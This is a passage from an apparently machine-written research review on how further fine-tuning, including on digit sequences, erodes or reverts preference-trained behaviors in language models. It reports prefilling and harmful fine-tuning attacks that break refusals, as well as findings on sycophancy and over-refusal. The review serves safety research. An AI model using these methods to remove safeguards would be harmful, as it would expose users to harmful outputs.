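Preference-trained behavior might also be fragile because it depends on so few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions and compared chat models with their base models at each token position $k$, using

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big].$$

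In the Llama 2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. The comparison covers all training after pretraining, so it does not show how much of the pattern came from preference training.

The first few tokens of a response can determine whether a model refuses, because the rest of the response follows from them. Llama 2 7B's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. This fell to 16.4% when the researchers began its answers with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Starting a chat model's answers with the first tokens of a harmful one raised its rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%. Fine-tuning can also act through the first tokens. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate for the chat version of Llama 2 7B from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most at those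 tokens.

Later work explains part of this pattern and extends it beyond refusals. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves that the training gradient concentrates on the positions where a response becomes harmful or safe and vanishes after them. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the pattern to gradients that weaken as the response goes on. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) finds that DPO models and reward models trained on only the early part of each response do as well as or better than those trained on full responses.

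A token's probability may matter more than its position, though. *ConfPO* (2025) restricted preference training to tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and AlpacaEval 2 scores improved more than with training on all tokens. Training only on high-probability tokens brought no gain. Small changes to a few positions also occur outside preference training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards left over 83% of token positions almost unchanged with one method and over 98% with another.

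Shallowness is not inevitable either. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a request before answering it. The difference between the trained and untrained versions then spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision. Caution in a model that reasons before it answers may therefore lie outside its first words.

Digit training is relevant to this account because every target starts with a digit, so the training directly changes the model's first-token predictions. If this change carries over to ordinary prompts, a slightly different opening could make the whole response more like the base model's, possibly within a few training steps. Supplying the original opening should then restore the original behavior. If the response still differed, the training would have to have changed the model's predictions beyond the opening as well.

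*When Safety Routing Breaks* includes a version of this test after Alpaca training. Starting Llama 3.1's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. The researchers take this as a sign that the safety training survived inside the model. But Llama 2's base model, which had no safety training, also mostly refused after such an opening. A more informative test would give the same opening to the SFT checkpoint, the DPO checkpoint and the fine-tuned model, and compare what follows.

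### Sensitive directions and output routing

The geometric account in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* concerns the weights. For a small change $\Delta\theta$, it measures the damage to a behavior by

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher matrix for that behavior. A few directions in weight space account for most of $F$, so small movements along them do most of the damage. An update of length $\rho$ in a random direction would cost only $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$ on average, where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$ and $n$ is the number of weights. With billions of weights, a random push would almost always miss the sensitive directions.

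Fine-tuning can still move the weights along these directions in two ways. If its gradient $g$ points partly along them from the start, the movement grows in proportion to training time $t$ and the damage with $t^2$. If $g$ has no component along them at first, the curvature of the new loss can change $g$ as the weights move along it, bending the path toward them. The movement then grows at least as fast as $t^2$ and the damage at least as fast as $t^4$. Doubling a short training run would therefore multiply the damage by at least 16, and the behavior would appear to collapse suddenly after changing little at first.

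When a model is fine-tuned on digits it generated itself, the average gradient is zero at the start, so the first updates have no consistent direction and reflect only sampling noise. Random digits produce a nonzero average gradient, but nobody has measured whether it moves the model along the directions that control warmth or refusals.

The available tests are indirect. The researchers fine-tuned two small chat models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, which measures how far an update moves along the sensitive directions. When all the weights were trainable, the score mostly separated data that damaged safety from data that did little harm, but it failed to do so with LoRA adapters. The $t^4$ law itself remains untested because measuring the curvature required too much computation. Finding that updates with high overlap scores left the behavior intact would count against the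 account.

Even if the law holds, it can't establish that the model reverts to its SFT checkpoint. The theory assumes that the aligned model is already optimal, so it counts every change as damage, whether the model returns to that checkpoint or ends up somewhere new. It predicts how fast the model changes, but not in which direction or how easily it can recover.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes that safety training mainly connects the model's internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one weight matrix of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answering science questions. Converting each layer's activations into word scores showed that refusal words still gained strength in the later layers,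 but compliance words rose earlier and higher.

They also copied the last layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliance words. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a normalization step and the output matrix follow the last layer, so copying its activations almost copies the safety-trained model's answer.

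If the connection fails while the representation survives, recovery should be easy. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and fifty were enough after training on 5,000. But the paper doesn't report how many examples a model without safety training would need, so recovery may have been quick because refusal is easy to teach. The relearning experiment by Huang and colleagues is better evidence for a surviving trace because it varied the amount of earlier training.

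For fine-tuning on digits, the routing account predicts that refusals could fail quickly while the information behind them remains readable in the middle layers. The account would be wrong if that information disappeared along with the refusals. It does not predict that the model will generally return to the SFT checkpoint's behavior, because a model with a disrupted connection tends to give whichever response is then strongest.

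### Suppression, drift and erosion

A model can stop showing a behavior long before it loses the ability to produce it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the rules that were left out, but internally they continued to treat those rules and the retained ones as equivalent for orders of magnitude more training steps.

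Suppression of the deleted rules and loss of their representations depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. The optimizer, Adam, makes every update about the same size, so the weights move about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps if successive updates agree in direction, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if the directions fluctuate at random. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ in the first case and $1/\eta^2$ in the second. Across three learning rates, the time to suppress the rules scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time to lose their representations scaled as $1/\eta^2$. At a learning rate ten times lower, suppression would take ten times as long and loss of the representations a hundred times as long.

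The same separation appeared in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped producing good French before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only afterwards. The model recovered French immediately when Luo and colleagues reintroduced it before that point, but much more slowly when they reintroduced it later. Tests on two code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar separation only in some cases.

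If preference training works the same way, it makes curt replies rare without removing the model's ability to write them. This would explain how the model's earlier style could return after training on data that contains no examples of it. It would not explain why training on digits should bring that style back, because digits don't make warm replies less likely in the way that English text steadily makes French less likely.

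When a model is fine-tuned on exact samples of its own digits, there is at first only noise and no steady pull. The model should then stay stable for a long time, drift slowly in no particular direction, and recover poorly. An early, consistent return would contradict this prediction, and a return whose timing scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, $1/\eta$, would point to a steady pull. These predictions are tentative because Luo and colleagues mostly fine-tuned on a subset of what the model already knew. New grammar rules produced a different pattern of forgetting and relearning, and random digits may be closer to that case.

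Even a steady pull does not have to lead back to an earlier checkpoint. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, distinguish two ways in which new training can displace old behavior. In a collision, a few updates strongly contradict what the model expects. In erosion, many weak conflicts add up. To detect collisions, they compute the energy of each training token $y$,

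$$E = 1-2\pi_\theta(y)+\sum_j \pi_\theta(j)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If a model gives 95% to one token and 1% to the token in the data, the energy is about 1.88, close to the maximum of 2. If it spreads its probability evenly over 100 numbers and the data contains one of them, the energy is 0.99. Random digits would therefore rarely cause collisions unless the model confidently expected a different number, such as the next in a sequence. Erosion is the more likely danger.

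Ren and colleagues showed erosion by training models on the math problems in GSM8K and then testing them on multiple-choice questions. GSM8K solutions tend to open with phrases such as "To solve this". During training, probability shifted from the answer letters (A, B, C and D) to these openings. Ignoring training tokens with very high energy reduced collisions but hardly affected this shift. Using a different response format for the math training largely protected the multiple-choice behavior while still letting the models learn the math, and when they swapped the formats, the damage followed the formats.

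By this account, training on digits should gradually push a model toward short, unformatted, digit-like replies, especially to prompts that resemble the training prompts. This would fit the earlier finding that training Qwen2.5-3B on random digits shifted probability from the twelve animals to other openings, if those openings included numbers.

The format result suggests a direct test of the erosion explanation, which is to train one copy of a DPO checkpoint on digits as chat replies and another on the same digits as plain text. If the explanation is right, chat behavior should degrade much more in the first copy and recover when the chat uses a different response format. If both copies lost the same amount of warmth and neither became more likely to start a reply with a digit, erosion would be the wrong explanation.

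## Which behaviors regress and which persist

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reported early evidence that chat models refuse fewer harmful requests after training on ordinary instruction data. The damage was smaller than after training on adversarial examples, according to *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026). Ordinary instruction data includes helpful answers, so this result can't show whether training on digits or filler would have the same effect.

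Researchers have since measured many other behaviors after harmless training, mostly on data with content, and the results are uneven.

### Fifteen measures after math and code training

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* reports the broadest test. The researchers took four finished chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained all their weights on math or programming problems. They used SFT on reference solutions in some runs and RLVR in others. They compared each trained model with its original on 15 measures, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, instruction-following, and stated attitudes to power and shutdown.

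| Change from the original chat model (60 comparisons) | After SFT | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change, in points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Measures classified as shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Measures equivalent to the original within 5 points | 32 | 47 |
| Uncertain | 10 | 10 |

Under SFT, 28 scores rose, 30 fell and two stayed the same, with changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. The changes were beneficial about as often as they were harmful, whereas a general loss of alignment would have worsened most measures. Either reversion or undirected drift could produce this mixture, and the researchers had no earlier checkpoint to tell which had occurred.

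The advantage of RLVR is also less clear than it looks in the table. RLVR used a quarter to half the learning rate of SFT and included a KL penalty, and each combination of model, method and dataset had only one seed.

Math and code solutions are unrelated to harm, flattery or shutdown, so they count as semantically empty for those measures. This makes the study more relevant to fine-tuning on digits than most instruction-tuning experiments. As with GSM8K, though, every training example shows a request being fulfilled, which could itself weaken refusals.

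### Refusal of harmful requests

Fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* sorted harmful requests into 13 categories and labeled each of its 213 public adapters as safer, riskier or largely unchanged in each category. On one set of held-out adapters, a baseline that always answered "unchanged" was right for 65% of adapter-category pairs with Qwen3-14B and 54% with Gemma 3 12B, so more than half of these pairs showed little change. The adapters' owners had trained them for many purposes, so these results give a rough picture of ordinary fine-tuning and do not test the effect of semantically empty data.

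Whether returning to the SFT checkpoint would weaken refusals depends on how preference training changed them. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that preference training can remove a large share of refusals. They took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, pretrained on about 49 billion tokens, and continued pretraining it for another 500 million tokens in two branches. One branch used web text, and the other used safety text containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. Both branches then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals.

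After SFT, the web-text branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text branch 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks. Lu and colleagues then trained copies of both branches in four ways. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell.

| Training after SFT | Web-text branch | Safety-text branch |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on about 60,000 pairs rated by AI | 32.2 | 24.0 |
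| DPO on about 20,000 pairs rated by people | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on number puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

If the DPO model in the first row went back to behaving like its SFT checkpoint, its refusal rate on harmful requests would rise by as much as 32 points. This is an inference, because Lu and colleagues did not train the model further after DPO, but it is consistent with Goodfire's comparison of the OLMo 2 7B checkpoints on harmful requests that include a formatting instruction. An evaluator who looks only for lost refusals would miss this change or mistake it for an improvement.

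The safety-text branch kept more of its refusals through DPO, but it also refused more harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so some of the extra caution would not be useful.

The two arithmetic rows come close to a direct test of empty data. Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has nothing to do with harm, yet training on 4,000 such problems lowered the web-text branch's refusal rate by about 17 points, despite a KL penalty toward the SFT checkpoint. However, the lost refusals came from SFT, not preference training, and the models learned from rewards on their own answers instead of from fixed targets.

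Training this experiment's DPO checkpoints on arithmetic would therefore clearly separate two explanations. Refusals should rise if the models return toward their SFT checkpoints, and fall further if they only become less cautious.

The losses are probably larger here than they would be in a fully trained model. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from a checkpoint with about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, the web-text branch still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, so it can't have lost more than about 15 points. The preference stage also barely lowered the safety score of the finished OLMo 2 7B.

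The two branches had almost identical refusal rates after SFT, and DPO changed their weights by almost the same amount, yet one lost more refusals than the other. Two further branches had earlier been trained on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. DPO lowered the refusal rate by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 points when it came first. A refusal score measured before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much refusal will remain afterward, at least in small models at this early stage.

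### Caution in agents that use tools

Plaut provides the strongest evidence that preference-trained caution can last. The experiments used 144 tasks in which a model works with simulated tools, and safety meant avoiding risky actions rather than refusing requests. In one task, a user asks the model to raise a patient's metformin dose without specifying the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

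Plaut trained four chat models with DPO and LoRA adapters, first on preferences for safe behavior and then on preferences for helpful behavior. Write $S$ for a model with only the safety training, $H$ for one with only the helpfulness training, and $S,H$ for one with both in that order. Safety persistence is

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}.$$

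A value of 1 means the second stage left safety unchanged, and 0 means the model ended up no safer than with helpfulness training alone. For example, Phi 4 scored 2.66 out of 3 after safety training, 2.39 after both stages and 1.55 after helpfulness training alone, so its persistence was $(2.39-1.55)/(2.66-1.55)=0.76$. Helpfulness persistence is the same calculation with safety and helpfulness swapped.

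With rank-64 adapters and $\beta=0.05$, average persistence was 0.80 for safety and 0.17 for helpfulness. With rank-16 adapters, the averages were 0.84 and 0.11. Safety training therefore mostly survived later helpfulness training but almost completely overrode earlier helpfulness training.

This measure uses the helpfulness-only model as its baseline, so it is not a reversion fraction. But Plaut also reports scores for the original chat models, so we can calculate one. With rank-16 adapters and $\beta=0.05$, the four models' average safety score was 1.35 originally, 2.39 after safety training and 2.24 after the helpfulness stage. The reversion fraction toward the original model is therefore about 0.14. This is one of the few studies that measured models before preference training, after it and again after further training.

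The later helpfulness training may have been too weak to be a demanding test. Plaut acknowledges that it might have been ineffective, and the scores give some support to this. In the same rank-16 runs, the original models averaged 2.22 on helpfulness, and models trained only on helpfulness averaged 2.21. The training did raise the helpfulness score of the safety-trained models, but only from 1.48 to 1.62.

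The result also doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning on digits. The second stage used meaningful data about similar tasks, and its DPO loss penalized the model for moving away from the safety-trained checkpoint, which the SFT loss on digits does not do. Plaut argues that this penalty can't explain the persistence, because the first stage had an equally strong one and still changed the models a great deal.

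### Sycophancy

Whether a return to the SFT checkpoint's behavior would raise or lower sycophancy depends on the model family. Yang and colleagues used one benchmark, SycEval, to measure how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Preference training lowered this rate in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but raised it by 3.3 points in OLMo 3. Returning to the SFT checkpoint would therefore make SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 more sycophantic and OLMo 3 slightly less so.

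During SFT, models in all three families became much more likely to validate the user and to answer indirectly. A model would keep these habits if it returned to its SFT checkpoint but lose much of them if it returned to its base model.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy often grows during preference training, and explains when this should happen. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic responses are overrepresented among the responses with high rewards. The formula for the ideal preference-trained model leads to the same condition. Let $A$ be the set of flattering responses to a prompt. Preference training multiplies their total probability by

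$$\frac{\Pr_{\pi^*}(A\mid x)}{\Pr_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(A\mid x)}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid y\in A\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of the SFT checkpoint's responses are flattering, and that the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 1.5 for these and 1 for the others. The overall average is 1.2, so preference training multiplies the share of flattering responses by 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, raising it to 50%. A complete return to the SFT checkpoint's behavior would lower the share to 40%. If flattering responses had the lower average instead, the factor would be below 1 and a return would increase flattery. Researchers with access to the reward model and the SFT checkpoint could estimate this factor before fine-tuning and predict whether flattery should rise or fall as a model reverts.

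The models that wrote the preference data can also affect the fine-tuned model's behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO can pass on a teacher's tendency to agree with users even when the data is neutral. The researchers did not thoroughly remove references to the behavior, so their data is less strictly controlled than number sequences. Still, a later round of DPO on neutral-looking data could add sycophancy that neither earlier checkpoint had.

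There is less evidence about how further training affects sycophancy. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) as evidence that seemingly harmless fine-tuning can increase it. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, sycophancy worsened early in some SFT runs on math or code and then partly recovered. Even as it recovered, the models' internal activations kept moving away from those of the original model. A single test at the end of training would have missed most of the change.

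Sycophancy scores also depend heavily on how researchers compute them. Lu and colleagues ranked their branches by sycophancy in three ways, using answer-option probabilities with a chat template, the same probabilities without one, and the answers the models generated in chat. The ranking changed with the method, so they drew no conclusion from it. A study of digit training should score generated chat answers, because users see these, and check that the result holds under another method.

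### Truthfulness

Truthfulness and hallucination were among the measures that changed most after SFT on math and code in the task-adaptation study. RLVR usually changed them little, but Llama 3.1 8B was a large exception. After RLVR, it answered more of the questions on a hallucination benchmark, and its rate of made-up answers rose considerably. It also became better at refusing adversarial requests, so it did not become less cautious in every respect.

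OLMo 2 7B is useful for testing reversion because its SFT and DPO checkpoints score differently on TruthfulQA. Answers to individual questions would be more informative than the total score, since general damage would also lower the total. If the SFT checkpoint repeats a misconception that the DPO checkpoint does not, a reverting model should start to repeat it, while a damaged model should also make mistakes that neither checkpoint makes.

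Training on digit continuations could teach a model to always answer, which might also make it less likely to respond that it doesn't know something. It might then answer questions about people or places that don't exist. No digit experiment described so far has measured truthfulness.

### Format, tone and persona

Format changes readily, even after training on tasks that have nothing to do with it. In the task-adaptation study, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on math solutions, and its score for following explicit instructions about format, structure and content had dropped by 7.4 points at the first test during training and by 11.8 points at the end. Sycophancy, by contrast, partly recovered during training. One likely reason for the drop in instruction following is that every reference solution follows the conventions of a math textbook, whatever a user might want.

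This finding probably carries over to digits, which are not semantically empty for this behavior because their format is rigid. But the damage can stay narrow, as it did in Qwen2.5-7B's replies after control training on digits.

Tone needs to be measured separately, because it can change while refusals stay the same. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B several personas and asked where to buy steroids. The caring, casual, poetic and sarcastic versions all refused, so a refusal benchmark would score them alike even though they answered in very different ways.

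Maiya and colleagues trained three chat models on 11 personas, using DPO to favor answers in character, then SFT on text in which the model described itself or talked to another copy of itself. These personas were more resistant to prompts designed to break them than personas created by a system prompt or by steering the model's activations. The SFT stage strengthened the personas, which shows that SFT after DPO doesn't necessarily undo what DPO taught. But the SFT data expressed the persona throughout, so this result is no reason to expect that SFT on digits would also preserve DPO-trained behavior.

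These models would suit a direct test because the trained versions and the original chat models are all public. Maiya and colleagues also developed a suitable measure. They ask a model to adopt one of two traits without naming it, have a judge guess the trait from the answer, and rank about 150 traits by how often the model prefers them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the same persona. If training on digits returned the models to their original characters, the correlation should drop again, and each model's ranking should become more like that of its original chat model.

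### Stated values

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested whether a newly taught value survives unrelated training. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct compassion for animals, using either long documents or questions with compassionate answers, then trained it further on conventional instruction data. A judge model scored its answers to 26 questions about animal welfare.

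| Training | Taught with documents | Taught with questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion data only | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| Plus 2,500 ordinary instruction examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| Plus 5,000 ordinary instruction examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model had lost most of its advantage after 2,500 examples and essentially all of it after 5,000. Its final score of 52.2% may reflect the level that ordinary instruction data produces rather than surviving compassion. The other model's score rose to nearly the same level, and in a separate experiment ordinary instruction training raised the score of a base model that had no compassion training.

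Some of the effect lasted. Models trained on text about animal welfare also showed more compassion for people than models trained on text about urban density, and this difference remained after instruction training. In another experiment, later training with SFT greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not.

This evidence comes from training on data with content, and it concerns a value learned from documents or SFT instead of preference training. It shows how quickly training on unrelated instructions can remove a recently added value, but those instructions also taught the model a new way to answer questions, which digits would not do.

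Some decisions appear to resist even training that is meant to change them. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked two chat models whether to remove or allow online posts and medical claims. They then gave the models a stricter or more permissive policy, and measured the override success rate, or the share of conflicting decisions that changed:

$$\text{OSR}=\frac{\text{decisions that switched to the new policy's direction}}{\text{decisions that conflicted with that direction}}.$$

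Barreto and colleagues call the remainder, $1-\text{OSR}$, alignment inertia. Under a stricter policy for medical claims, a system prompt changed only 10.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's decisions to allow a claim. They also trained adapters on examples of each new policy, which lowered the success rate compared with the system prompt alone in all four tests with Mistral 7B and in two of four with Llama. Three of the six tests where the rate fell had only about a third of the planned training examples.

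The measure probably overstates resistance because, for a stricter policy, it counts every item the model had originally allowed, including items the policy would also allow. In the hate speech results, after training on the stricter policy, Llama changed its decision on 75% of the hateful posts and 79% of the offensive ones, but on only 5% of the posts that were neither. A policy against offensive content should allow posts that are neither, so much of the apparent resistance could be correct behavior.

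The comparison is with the model's own earlier decisions, not with an earlier checkpoint. A model that resists an opposing policy may still be unstable when trained on digits.

The table brings together the evidence for each behavior. A return refers to the SFT checkpoint unless the table names another.

| Behavior | Direction | Evidence and type of data | Was an earlier checkpoint measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
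| Refusal of harmful requests | Often weaker after harmless training; a return could strengthen it | Instructions, math and code; arithmetic in Lu and colleagues | Yes, in Lu and colleagues, but with no training after DPO |
| Caution when using tools | Mostly persists | Plaut: later DPO on helpfulness | Yes, the original chat model |
| Sycophancy | Mixed; a return could raise or lower it | *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*: math and code; Yang and colleagues: comparison of training stages | Only in the comparison of stages |
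| Truthfulness | Uneven; one model made up more answers | *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*: math and code | No |
| Following format instructions | Weaker in Qwen2.5-3B | The same study: math | No |
| Tone and persona | Unknown after unrelated training | Maiya and colleagues: adversarial prompts and training on the persona itself | The original chat model, but with no unrelated training afterwards |
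| Compassion for animals | Lead over the comparison model disappears | Brazilek and Tidmarsh: ordinary instructions | No, the comparison is with another trained model |
| Content moderation decisions | Some resist change, though the measure overstates this | Barreto and colleagues: examples of an opposing policy | No, only the model's own earlier decisions |

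## Learning rate, training length and adapters

The experiments so far differ in their training settings as well as their data, and the settings alone can determine how much a model changes. Fine-tuning all the weights of OLMo 2 7B's preference-trained checkpoint at the learning rate of its SFT stage can make each update twenty times as large as the updates during preference training.

### How far the weights move

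Most fine-tuning runs use the optimizer Adam or its close variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients $g$ and a running average $v$ of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps and a tiny constant in the denominator, the update at step $t$ is

$$\Delta\theta_t=-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2.$$

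If the gradient is constant, $m$ equals $g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ equals its absolute value, so Adam moves the weight by exactly the learning rate $\eta$, however small the gradient is. If the gradient is instead pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\sqrt{v}$ is about $\sigma$, while averaging shrinks $m$ to a typical size of $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$, or $0.23\sigma$ at the usual $\beta_1=0.9$. The $\sigma$ cancels, leaving a typical step of $0.23\eta$. A model that trains on its own digits has an average gradient of zero at first, but Adam still moves its weights by about a quarter of the learning rate at every step. With plain gradient descent, the steps would shrink along with the gradients.

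Over $t$ steps, this gives the two displacements mentioned earlier, $\eta t$ for a steady gradient and $\eta\sqrt{t}$ for noise. The factor of 0.23 drops out of the second because each gradient eventually enters the sum of the averages $m$ with a total weight of one. Real gradients have both a mean $\mu$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is much larger than $\mu$, the steady part of the displacement is about $\eta t\mu/\sigma$ and the random part about $\eta\sqrt{t}$, so the steady part becomes larger after roughly $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ steps. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, this takes about 100 steps.

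In their digit experiments, Nief and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples for three passes with 66 examples per update, or about 455 updates. The learning rate started at $2\times10^{-4}$ and fell linearly. If it fell to zero, a steady gradient would move an adapter weight by about $2\times10^{-4}\times455/2=0.046$, and pure noise would move it by about $2\times10^{-4}\times\sqrt{455/3}=0.0025$, about 18 times less. Doubling the learning rate doubles both displacements. Training four times as long quadruples the displacement from a steady gradient but only doubles the displacement from noise.

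In the geometric account, damage is quadratic in the displacement, so damage from noise should grow as $\eta^2t$ and damage from a steady push as $\eta^2t^2$. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would then halve the damage from noise and leave the damage from a steady push unchanged. These predictions assume that the gradients behave the same way throughout the run, which is at best roughly true.

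### Tests of learning rate and batch size

The first tests on chat models appeared in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B for one pass over Alpaca with the officially recommended settings, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. They then tried a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ and batch sizes of 64, 32 and 16. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm.

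The displacement formulas predict this. One pass with batches of 16 takes eight times as many updates as one with batches of 128, though each gradient is noisier. When noise dominates, both parts of the displacement are proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{batch size}}$ for a fixed amount of data, so the weights move about 2.8 times as far. With the higher learning rate as well, they move about seven times as far. However, training for more passes did not always increase the share of harmful answers. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting also made the model worse at giving harmful answers, so a low score on such a test can be a sign of damage.

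Later tests of the learning rate mostly gave the same result. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks at $2\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$. The higher rate substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models and on most tasks. It also generally improved task accuracy, so someone who tunes only for accuracy will tend to pick the more damaging rate. Even at the lower rate, Mistral 7B, which already complied with 65.5% of the harmful requests before training, got substantially worse.

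Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings cause much of the damage attributed to fine-tuning. By carefully choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps, they reduced unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without losing task performance. They identified unsafe responses by matching keywords, so the absolute percentages are less reliable than those from a careful judge.

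Harmfulness varies less regularly with batch size than the formulas suggest. *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025) selected 100 benign examples from Dolly, of a kind that does unusual damage, and trained models on them. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above $5\times10^{-5}$, but it peaked at batch sizes of 10 to 20 and did not keep rising as batches got smaller.

A smaller learning rate can also lower a score more than a larger one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained the base model Qwen3-14B on reasoning examples. Its score for following explicit instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3% after one pass at $5\times10^{-5}$, but to 40.5% after one pass at $10^{-5}$. A second pass at the smaller rate raised it only to 41.6%. The model had no preference training to lose, so this is not an example of preference-trained behavior eroding. But it shows that a score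 need not fall steadily as the weights move, and that a short run at a low rate can end with a worse score than a longer or faster one.

For abilities other than safety, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found the usual trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. Higher learning rates could improve the new task but caused substantial losses on other tasks. In Qwen2.5 models, losses on different abilities were highly correlated across training settings. This pattern looks more like general damage than a return to an earlier checkpoint, which would lower some scores and raise others.

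All these tests used data with content, and the damage could rise with the learning rate at a different pace for random digits. In Ren and colleagues' math experiments, ignoring high-energy tokens protected general abilities more as the learning rate rose, which suggests that collisions cause a larger share of the damage at high rates. Random digits rarely cause collisions, so a high learning rate might do less harm with digits than with instructions. Nobody has run a learning-rate sweep on digits that measures refusals or warmth.

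### Rank, scaling and choice of layers

A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ can shift a weight matrix's output only within a space of at most $r$ dimensions. The factor $\alpha/r$ scales the adapter's contribution. Only matrices in the layers given adapters can change, but a change in an early layer affects everything computed after it. Nief and colleagues put adapters on the attention and feed-forward matrices and kept the embeddings and the output matrix frozen. They recovered most of a transmitted animal preference by switching on only the feed-forward adapters in the first half of the model, and only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt.

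Rank and learning rate interact through the scaling factor. At the start, $B$ is zero, so the gradient for $A$ is also zero and only $B$ moves. Adam changes each entry of $B$ by about $\eta$. The resulting change to the weight matrix is a sum of $r$ components multiplied by $\alpha/r$, and the parts of those components that lower the loss add up. The useful part of the first step is therefore proportional to

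$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\times r\times\eta=\alpha\,\eta.$$

If $\alpha$ is the same at every rank, the step size is too. Many experimenters, including Nief and colleagues, instead set $\alpha=r$, which makes the step grow in proportion to the rank. At the same learning rate, a rank-256 adapter then starts with a useful step 32 times as large as a rank-8 adapter's, so any difference in their behavior could come from the step size rather than the number of directions.

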